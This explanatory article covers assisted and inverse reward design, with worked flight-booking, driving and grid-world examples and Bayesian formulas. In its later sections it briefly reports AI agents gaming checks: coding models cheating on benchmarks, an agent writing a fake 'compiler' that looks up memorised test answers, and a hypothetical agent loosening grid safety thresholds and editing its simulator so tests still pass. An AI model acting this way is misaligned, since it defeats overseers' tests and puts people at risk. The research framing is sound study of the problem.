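# Assisted reward design: helping people write reward functions that hold up in new situations

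## Reward functions and how people write them

Assisted reward design is a method for writing reward functions, the numerical scores that agents such as robots and self-driving cars maximise. A designer writes a first version. A program then looks for situations in which that version may reward the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who corrects it before the agent goes into use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on a simulated car. The method builds on inverse reward design, a 2017 technique for inferring what a designer meant from the reward function she wrote.

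The problem behind both is common in engineering. A designer can't test a car in every traffic situation it will meet, so they tune the reward on a sample of situations. A reward that produces good driving in the sample can produce bad driving elsewhere. Explaining precisely what goes wrong requires some terms from reinforcement learning and a little probability.

### Agents, environments and rewards

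An agent here is a program that chooses one action after another. The usual mathematical description of its task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state based on the current state and action, a time limit, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. Everything except the reward function makes up the *environment*, which *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls a world model. In He and Dragan's driving task, an environment is a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones in particular starting positions, so moving one cone creates a different environment.

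A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Following a policy from the start to the time limit produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions along the way. The sum of the rewards on a trajectory $\xi$ is its *return*:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Some systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. An agent can find a high-return policy by trying things out, which is reinforcement learning, or compute one from a known model of the environment, which is planning. He and Dragan plan, in environments with no randomness and a fixed starting state, so a policy there comes down to a single trajectory.

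Designers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured quantities such as the distance to the next car:

$$R_w(\xi)=w\cdot\phi(\xi)=w_1\phi_1(\xi)+w_2\phi_2(\xi)+\dots$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals over the trajectory and $w$ lists the weights. The simulated car has six features.

| Feature | How it scores the car |
|---|---|
| Speed | Minus the squared gap between the car's speed and a goal speed |
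| Control effort | Minus the squared size of the steering and acceleration inputs |
| Lane position | A bell-shaped bonus that peaks at the centre of the target lane |
| Distance to cars | A bell-shaped penalty around each other car |
| Distance to obstacles | The same penalty around each traffic cone |
| Staying inside the fence | Zero on the road, then minus the distance beyond the edge |

A higher score is better on every feature, so the weights determine how much of one feature is worth giving up for another. Suppose the car needs to move left and another car is alongside. It can speed past, scoring −1 on speed and −3 on distance to cars, or drop back, scoring −4 and −1. These numbers are invented, and the other four features are equal. With both weights at 1, speeding past scores higher, at −4 against −5. If the weight on distance to cars is doubled, dropping back scores higher, at −6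 against −7.

Setting such exchange rates for a real car is hard. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list what a full driving reward might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. These come in different units. They suggest pricing everything in money, which would remove the need for weights, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A weighted sum may also fail to express the goal, for instance if a trip succeeds only when the car arrives *and* hits nothing. Even a sensible-looking feature can produce misleading scores. If progress earns the same reward for every stretch of the route, a taxi that always stops halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and never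 starts the rest.

### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The *true reward*, with weights $w^*$, is the function that would score behaviour as the designer wants it scored. He and Dragan assume that it exists, meaning that one set of weights gives the desired behaviour both in the environments available during development and in those the agent meets in use. Nobody writes this function down, and the designer instead writes a *proxy reward*, with weights $\tilde w$. The designer may also be writing on someone else's behalf. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions to suit another person's preferences.

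*Regret* measures the damage a wrong proxy does. Write $\xi_{w,M}$ for the best trajectory in environment $M$ according to weights $w$. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tilde w,M)=R_{w^*}(\xi_{w^*,M})-R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w,M})$$

The second trajectory is the best one under the proxy, but both trajectories are scored with the true reward. In the merging example, suppose the true reward has the doubled weight and the proxy has equal weights. The car speeds past and gets a true score of −7 when −6 was available, so the regret is 1. On an empty road the regret is 0, because the same drive is best under both sets of weights. A designer who tests only on empty roads will therefore never notice the mistake.

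Some environments offer much more reward than others, so He and Dragan report *relative* regret, which is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst true reward obtainable in that environment. If the worst manoeuvre in the example scored −26, the relative regret would be 1/20.

### Write, watch, revise

In practice, designers arrive at a proxy by trial and error. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and eight of the teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight described roughly the same process. They wrote a linear reward, trained the car, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or features until the driving satisfied them. Designers outside driving work in much the same way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they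 had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

He and Dragan describe this loop formally. The designer starts with a few environments and writes a proxy that works in them. Testing eventually reveals an environment where the proxy produces bad behaviour. She adds it to the set, writes a new proxy that works in the larger set, and repeats the process, sometimes after deployment. At every point the agent treats the current proxy as the true reward, even in environments she has not looked at yet.

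Language models now run much of the reward-design loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes the reward as program code, trains a policy on it, evaluates the result and revises the code. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly tune the coefficients. Other researchers have stopped writing a separate reward for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour against a description of the task, such as placing a bowl on a plate. A hand-written reward for that task might instead combine the distance to the plate with a test that the bowl is resting there and the gripper is open.

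### Whose limits make a reward go wrong?

The written reward and the designer's real objective can differ for two quite separate reasons, and the older literature concentrated on the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem in its own right. Their set-up has a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a *fitness* function that scores the agent's whole history by the designer's standard. The best reward is the candidate under which the agent achieves the highest expected fitness:

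$$R_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(A_M(R))\right]$$

$A_M(R)$ is the agent's behavior when it learns from reward $R$ in environment $M$. $F$ is fitness, which serves as the true reward here. $R_{\text{best}}$ is only the most useful signal to train on.

In Singh and colleagues' Hungry-Thirsty experiment, some reward functions worked better than rewarding fitness itself. The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it gains one point of fitness for each time step it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When the reward made being free of thirst too valuable, the agent did not eat often enough.

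In a follow-up, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) traced this kind of benefit to the agent's limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts worms in three dead-end corridors, planning a fixed number of steps ahead. It may need to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach a worm. At intermediate planning depths, a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently helped a great deal, because it made the bird search systematically when no worm was within planning range. When the bird planned eight steps ahead, the designer's own objective already gave the best behaviour.

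On that account, the problem should fade as agents get better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the same framework but put the limitation in the designer. She tries to choose a proxy reward that will lead the agent to score well by the true reward in the environment where she expects it to run, but she succeeds only approximately. A stronger agent does not help her, because it will pursue the mistaken proxy more effectively. Singh and colleagues could also compute fitness and search for the reward that maximised it, whereas here the true reward is hidden and somebody has to infer it.

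Booth and colleagues later found good evidence that designers are limited in this way, using a modified version of the same hungry-and-thirsty grid. They gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could. The available algorithms could all learn from the plain objective of one point for every step without hunger, so the agent's limits gave no reason to depart from it. Still, 97% added other incentives, and 53% ended up with a reward whose optimal policy did not match the task, mainly because they scored how good each state seemed and forgot that the agent maximises a sum. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 to being neither. This ranking of states looks reasonable, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

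### Prior, posterior, entropy and information gain

If the true reward is hidden, a program that helps the designer needs a way to represent its uncertainty, and Bayesian statistics provides one. A *prior* gives the probability of each possible answer before any evidence arrives. For example, if someone draws a coin without looking from a bag in which half the coins are ordinary and half have heads on both sides, the prior is 1/2 for each kind.

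The *posterior* gives the probabilities after the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observation if that answer is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a toss comes up heads, that chance is 1/2 for an ordinary coin and 1 for a two-headed coin. Multiplying each by its prior of 1/2 gives 1/4 and 1/2, so the posterior is 1/3 for ordinary and 2/3 for two-headed. Tails would have ruled out the two-headed coin.

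*Entropy* measures the remaining uncertainty. For answers with probabilities $p_i$, it is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, in bits. The entropy of the coin's identity is 1 bit before the toss, 0.92 bits after heads, and zero after tails.

*Expected information gain* is the average amount by which an experiment will reduce entropy. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that the gain is an average because the experimenter has to choose an experiment before knowing its outcome. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. If we toss it, heads has probability 3/4 and would leave 0.92 bits of entropy, while tails would leave none. The expected entropy after a toss is therefore 3/4 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, and the expected gain is 0.31 bits. Looking at both faces would gain the full bit. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits the statistician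 Dennis Lindley with proposing, in 1956, that experimenters pick the design with the largest expected gain.

In reward design, the hidden quantity is the true weights, the experiment is an environment shown to the designer, and the outcome is the proxy she writes for it. In the merging car example, asking for a reward on an empty road provides no information, because both sets of weights produce the same driving there. If the two sets are equally probable, asking about the merge provides one bit of information when the designer never makes mistakes, and somewhat less when she does.

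### The assisted loop

He and Dragan's method puts these pieces into the designer's ordinary cycle of writing and revising.

1. The designer writes a proxy that gives good behaviour on a small starting set of environments.
2. The program updates its posterior over the true weights. It takes the proxy as evidence about those environments only, so weights that would have produced equally good behaviour there stay in play, however differently they would act elsewhere.
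3. The program draws candidate environments from the development set, estimates the expected information gain of each, and proposes the highest-scoring one. The development set could be a large log of recorded driving, a range of possible positions for cars and cones, or a generative model of traffic.
4. The designer looks at the proposed environment and revises her proxy, either so that it works on all the environments so far or for the new one alone. Her revision is new evidence, and the program returns to step 2.

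The goal is high true reward in the deployment environments, but the program has no access to them, so it optimises for information gain instead. If it knew the true weights exactly, the agent could plan with them anywhere and its regret would be zero. To keep the computation manageable, He and Dragan plan only one question ahead, although planning several at once might work better. The program can only propose environments from the development set. He and Dragan say the method works best when that set is large enough to include every scenario the agent will meet in use, and that a drastically different deployment would expose the agent to unanticipated failures.

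## Why a hand-written reward fails in situations it was not tuned on

Alice wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She likes low prices, but she would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. The true cost of a flight to her is therefore

$$\text{true cost}=\text{price}+5\times\text{stop}+3\times\text{overnight}$$

where *stop* and *overnight* are each 1 or 0, and the reward is minus the cost. She has never worked this formula out. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, used a flight-shopping assistant of this kind to show how careful tuning can still leave a reward wrong. The example here adapts theirs.

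Alice tunes the program on two daytime flights, a $7 nonstop and a $6 flight with one stop. Her first proxy is the price alone, and the program picks the $6 flight. She prefers the nonstop, so she changes the proxy to price + 5 × stop. The proxy cost is now 7 for the nonstop and 11 for the other flight, so the program picks the nonstop and she stops tuning. Later the program chooses between a $10 overnight flight and a $12 daytime flight, both nonstop. It buys the overnight flight, which has a true cost of 13, while the daytime flight has a true cost of 12, so the regret is 1.

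Her weight on stops was exactly right. She forgot about overnight flights because neither of the flights she tuned on was one.

### Many rewards pass the same tests

Suppose Alice had written price + *a* × stop + *b* × overnight. In development, the program picks the right flight whenever 7 < 6 + *a*, so any *a* above 1 works. The other weight, *b*, has no effect on this choice. Her test would have given the same result if she had set *b* to 3, to 0, or to −50, which would have made the program favor overnight flights. In the later choice, the program picks the daytime flight only if 10 + *b* > 12, so *b* must be above 2. The true value is 3, but Alice left the term out, which is equivalent to setting *b* to 0.

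The same thing happens with any weighted sum of features. If the designer wants trajectory $\xi^*$ in some environment, a proxy passes the test there when

$$w\cdot\left(\phi(\xi^*)-\phi(\xi)\right)\ge 0\quad\text{for every alternative }\xi$$

Each alternative rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that pass all the tests form a cone, and the designer's proxy is just one point in it. Adding environments usually narrows the cone. But if a feature never varies in the development set, it drops out of every inequality, and no number of tests on that set will constrain its weight.

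As Mindermann and colleagues point out, a person who had only watched Alice tune her program could not tell what she thinks of overnight flights either. That person could ask her, but the program just picks the option that scores best under the weights she wrote, and a missing term has the same effect as a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the same argument about robots that meet a new type of terrain.

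Optimisation also tends to pick options that the reward overrates. If airlines discount overnight flights because most travellers dislike them, a program that considers only price and the number of stops will buy them more often than one that picks at random. The more flights it can search, the more likely it is to find one that is very cheap for a reason Alice did not think to mention.

### Omissions, stand-ins and wrong weights

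Alice could have made other mistakes and still passed her test. Suppose the nonstop flight she tuned on took four hours and the one-stop flight took seven. She might have penalised long trips, thinking this would penalise stops too. Or she might have penalised stops too lightly.

| Mistake | Proxy cost | Later choice (all true costs in brackets) | Program buys | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity never weighed | price + 5 × stop | $10 overnight nonstop (13) or $12 daytime nonstop (12) | Overnight | 1 |
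| Features that agree in development and part later | price + 5 × (over six hours) | $9 nonstop, seven hours (9) or $6 one-stop, five hours (11) | One-stop | 2 |
| Wrong trade-off between known features | price + 2 × stop | $9 nonstop (9) or $6 one-stop (11) | One-stop | 2 |

The last two later choices involve daytime flights. All three proxies pick the $7 nonstop in development.

A wrong trade-off shows up once Alice sees a choice where the price difference lies between her weight and the true one, and the problem with the long-trip penalty shows up when she sees a slow nonstop next to a quick connection. An omission is harder to fix, because somebody has to think of the missing quantity and measure it before anyone can weight it correctly.

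### Rewards that experts wrote

Booth and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty experiment comes closest to a direct test of the argument on human designers. Food and water could lie in any two corners of the grid, and the 30 participants had to write one reward that worked in all twelve possible layouts. The layout changed each time a participant trained a new agent. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for every submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the plain objective did.

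Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed with food and water in adjacent corners, and 14 (47%) passed with them in opposite corners. Those 14 passed in every layout, so 11 people had written a reward that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hardest.

One of them gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one, and 1 for being neither. In the smaller of the two grids, food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layouts and 9 in the hardest. Thirst can return at any step, so the agent's chance of finishing the walk before it is thirsty again is 0.73 in the easiest layouts and 0.39 in the hardest. In the hardest layouts, that chance is so low that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, hungry, and collect the 0.5.

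The study used one toy task, and all but one of the participants were students. Professional designers get more than an hour, but they also have to handle far more than twelve layouts.

Tuned rewards in the same study also often failed to carry over to a different learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried another reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. That figure measures overfitting to the learning algorithm, not how the rewards perform in new environments.

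Published driving rewards contain mistakes that can be found before anyone trains a car. Knox and colleagues used nine of them to score two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The drive that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine rewards.

They then calculated how often a car could crash and still score as well on average as a parked one. If a fraction $p$ of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway, the break-even point satisfies

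$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Take an invented reward of 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. The break-even $p$ is 0.9, or nine completed trips per crash, and with 10 km trips that makes one collision every 95 km. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.)

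Knox and colleagues argue that a team need not keep the crash penalty light to stop a beginner agent from learning never to move. The team can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The researchers also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded driving habits as well as results, for example by penalising lane changes. A lane-change penalty is a stand-in for safe driving, and it fails when the safe choice is to move away from an erratic pedestrian.

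These calculations show what the rewards would favour if an agent had to choose, but not how often the trained cars crashed. A later paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a metric of how well a reward matches a person's preferences over behaviour, and warned that the metric can mislead when the stated preferences differ from what the person believes.

### Stronger agents

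A reward can also fail in a familiar environment because the agent has improved. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulations. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored the results with the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

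"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the flaws into three types. In *misweighting*, the reward makes the wrong trade-off between goals. In an *ontological* error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same goal, though the paper also counts one case here where the reward simply leaves something out. In a *scope* error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

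| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Larger networks lowered the true reward? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
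| COVID policy | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Smooth movement weighted too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies did damage, while four of the other five did. With only nine hand-made examples, this difference is weak evidence at most. "No" also refers only to network size; longer training did lower the true reward in the Atari game with the underweighted movement term.

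The speed proxy is an example of a sudden drop. A car on a ramp has to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks let it merge, which slows the other cars a little, so a team that had tuned this reward with a small network would have seen nothing wrong. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp for good. Because the highway cars far outnumber it, average speed goes up, but the stopped car never arrives and the average commute gets longer.

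Checking whether the proxy and true rewards correlate would not have given much warning either, because in most of the tasks they correlated strongly, even on the trained agents' behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

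*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later observed that designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An optimiser moves the agent into states that ordinary drivers rarely reach, such as a car parked on a ramp, where that correlation no longer holds. The paper counts this as reward hacking when the true reward falls below what the ordinary behaviour would have earned. Penalising the agent for visiting different states from the ordinary policy improved the true reward in all the paper's environments, several of which came from Pan and colleagues.

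Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. We can't infer from randomly generated rewards how often this happens with rewards that people write, but the result is evidence against the idea that optimising an imperfect proxy always backfires.

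Results from language models are mixed on whether stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, similar to the sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

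Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each separate feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Every model scored near the maximum on the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. But the two benchmarks measure different things. A weak model that tries honestly and fails to make the features work together also has a large gap in SpecBench, so some of what Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking may be lack of skill.

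### The catastrophe theorem

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants.

In their model, the true reward $r^*$ depends only on the outcome. The designer fixes a proxy $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximises the proxy exactly. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, chosen to lie between the results of two baseline agents. The first agent acts with no information, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and does little harm. The second is fully competent but maximises an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the world into something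 worthless.

For average performance to reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the average value of maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. $D$ measures how different a coin with probability $V^\dagger$ of heads is from one with probability $\varepsilon$. A capable agent's best chance of bringing about a given outcome varies between environments, and $p_{\max}$ is the average of that chance for the outcome where the average is highest. $p_{\max}$ matters because the environment may put any particular good outcome out of reach, so the proxy has to identify up to roughly $1/p_{\max}$ fallbacks.

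The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p_{\max}=10^{-9}$, $D$ is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is too much to write by hand, but it is a small dataset by current standards. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent takes terabytes, and that the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes.

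The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is statistically independent of all the others, so the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's reward from another's. Alice's preferences don't fit this assumption, because three numbers determine how she ranks every possible flight. If the true reward for He and Dragan's simulated car is a weighted sum of six features, six 32-bit numbers, or 192 bits, are enough to specify it. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a reward, but it assumes that the rewards of different groups of outcomes are independent, which still rules out a weighted sum.

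So a lot depends on whether a manageable list of features can capture what people want. That is plausible for flights, but much less clear for Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages. In their example, most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

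Marklund and colleagues note other limits to their result, leaving open what happens with systems that stop training early and then run unchanged, as most current ones do. They also prove that a sufficiently restrained optimiser can beat the do-nothing baseline with a proxy that carries very little information. They suggest that the agent could keep asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. In assisted reward design, the designer answers questions before deployment. This gets more information from the designer, but if the agent then maximises a fixed reward, the theorem's requirement still applies wherever its assumptions hold.

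### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A trained agent can misbehave in new situations even with a perfect reward. Suppose Alice writes the full formula, including the penalty of 3 for overnight flights, and a neural network learns to buy tickets by practising only on daytime flights. The overnight term is zero in every example, so it never affects the training. The network may learn a rule like "buy the cheapest nonstop", which would make it choose the $10 overnight flight over the $12 daytime one, the same bad flight as before. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

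She can tell the two failures apart by scoring both flights with the reward she wrote. Under her original proxy, the overnight flight gets a penalty of 10 and the daytime flight 12, so the program followed her reward and she has to change it. Under the full formula, the penalties are 13 and 12, so the reward was fine and the network needs more training on overnight flights. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar check for suspected loopholes, which is to change the agent's behaviour just enough to remove the bad part and see whether the original or the changed version scores higher.

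Assisted reward design deals only with mistakes in the reward. The car in He and Dragan's paper computes a new plan from the reward in each environment, so it has no learned behavior to carry over from training.

### When testing and revising is enough

There is a good case for simply testing a reward function and revising it. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that trial and error had probably caught them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, conjecture that manual revision can eventually produce usable rewards, though slowly and only with expertise that many people lack. They add that a proxy may need corrections in just a few places to recover the best behaviour. Even Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular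 failure once she knows about it, as Alice could fix her program after one bad ticket.

This works only if the failure turns up in testing. If one trip in 10,000 exposes a mistake, 1,000 randomly chosen test trips will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Concentrating on scenes that look difficult is quicker, but it can also miss failures. In one of He and Dragan's simulations, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

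Somebody also has to notice the failure, and a good test score can hide it. In Zhao and colleagues' coding tasks, nearly all the programs passed the visible tests. But the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

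The tests must use an agent as strong as the one that will be deployed, or the team has to repeat them after every upgrade, because Pan and colleagues' larger networks failed on rewards that had worked with smaller ones. Discovering a mistake in use is acceptable only if the first failure does little harm. Alice loses the equivalent of a dollar when she discovers hers this way, but a car company has to find the situation in simulation before a missing penalty leads to a fatal collision.

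## Inferring what the designer meant from the reward she wrote

Alice's finished proxy, price + 5 × stop, has no term for overnight flights. Given that she tuned it on two daytime flights, a program can infer that the omission isn't evidence about what she wants. *Inverse reward design* is a method for making this kind of inference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the program five inputs: the proxy, the environment the designer wrote it for, the set of proxies she could have written, the set of rewards she might really want, and a model of how the agent behaves under any given reward. The program returns a probability for each possible true reward.

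The inference assumes that designers are likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to high true reward in the development environment. This likelihood depends on the behaviour the proxy produces there, not on how closely its formula resembles the true one. In Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem, by contrast, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward.

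### The designer model

The assumption becomes a formula for the probability that a designer with true weights $w^*$ writes the proxy $\tilde w$ for environment $M$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,M)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory the agent follows when it pursues $\tilde w$ in $M$. The formula takes an average because the agent may act partly at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume an agent that usually picks a high-scoring trajectory. The car in He and Dragan's paper always takes the best one, and so does Alice's program in the examples below. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. To get probabilities, the program computes the right-hand side for every proxy she could have written and divides each result by the total.

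Suppose Alice could have written only four proxies. In development, an agent optimizing either of the two with a stop penalty buys the $7 nonstop, which has a true reward of −7. An agent optimizing either of the other two buys the $6 flight with a stop, which has a true reward of −11. With $\beta=1$, each of the good proxies is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as each of the bad ones.

| Proxy cost | Flight bought | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β → ∞ |
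|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| price | One-stop | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0 |
| price + 3 × overnight | One-stop | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0 |
| price + 5 × stop | Nonstop | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.491 | 0.5 |
| price + 5 × stop + 3 × overnight | Nonstop | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.491 | 0.5 |

The reward in the last row is exactly what Alice wants, but under the model she is no more likely to write it than the proxy in the row above, because optimizing either one leads to buying the same flight.

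*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for using an exponential. Suppose all we know about a designer is that her choices fall short of the best available true reward by $\varepsilon$ on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the shortfall. A larger $\varepsilon$ means a smaller $\beta$. In the table, Alice loses an average of $2 at $\beta=0$ and about 7 cents at $\beta=1$.

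### Choosing beta

At $\beta=0$ the designer picks proxies at random, so her choice carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. As $\beta$ grows without limit, she always picks the best available proxy. Jeon and colleagues show that her choice then acts as a set of hard constraints, which let the program discard any candidate true reward under which another available proxy would have done better. For weighted sums, the surviving weights form a cone, much like the one left by development tests.

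Hard constraints are risky because people make mistakes. Suppose Alice had stopped tuning after her first attempt, a reward based on price alone, which led to buying the one-stop flight. The program is comparing two candidates, one in which she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and one in which she doesn't mind stops, each with a prior probability of one half. With $\beta=1$, the posterior for the $5 candidate falls to 2.4%, and later evidence could still raise it. With an infinite $\beta$, the posterior falls to zero and stays there, even though that candidate describes her view of stops exactly.

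Mindermann and colleagues warn that setting $\beta$ too low makes the inference inefficient, while setting it too high can make it overfit. They say that $\beta$ may need tuning to data from the particular application. In their experiments, they simulated the designer with $\beta=0.5$ and used the same value in the inference, so the program always had the right value, which would not be known for a real designer.

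The value of $\beta$ also depends on the units of the reward. If Alice counted in cents, every true reward would be 100 times larger, and $\beta=0.01$ would describe the same person.

### From the proxy back to the true reward

Bayes' rule turns the designer model around. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in development. For each candidate $w$,

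$$P(w\mid\tilde w,M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_i\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\phi_i)$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior and $\phi_i$ holds the feature totals that the agent would produce under the $i$-th proxy she could have written. $Z(w)$ is the *normalising constant*, the total that turns the exponentials into probabilities. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral.

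Now take two candidates for what Alice wants. Both have the right penalty of 5 for a stop. Candidate A has no penalty for overnight flights, and candidate B has the correct penalty of 3. Each starts with a probability of one half, and Alice writes price + 5 × stop. Neither development flight is overnight, so A and B give each flight the same true reward, and the table above applies to both. The probability of her proxy is 0.491 under A and 0.491 under B:

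$$P(A\mid\tilde w)=\frac{\tfrac12\times0.491}{\tfrac12\times0.491+\tfrac12\times0.491}=\frac12$$

The program has learned nothing about overnight flights. Her proxy has the same formula as candidate A, but that is not evidence for A over B. Changing $\beta$ or the list of available proxies would not help, since each proxy would still have the same probability under A as under B.

The result would have been the same if Alice had written the full formula, including the penalty of 3. This is a drawback of the method, because a designer who writes a weight of 3 probably means something by it, and the model ignores any weight that did not affect behaviour in development.

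The program does learn about stops. If we add a candidate C, in which Alice cares only about price, each of the three candidates starts with a prior probability of one third. Under C the nonstop is the worse choice, and the probability that Alice would write her proxy is 0.134. The posterior is then 44% for A, 44% for B and 12% for C.

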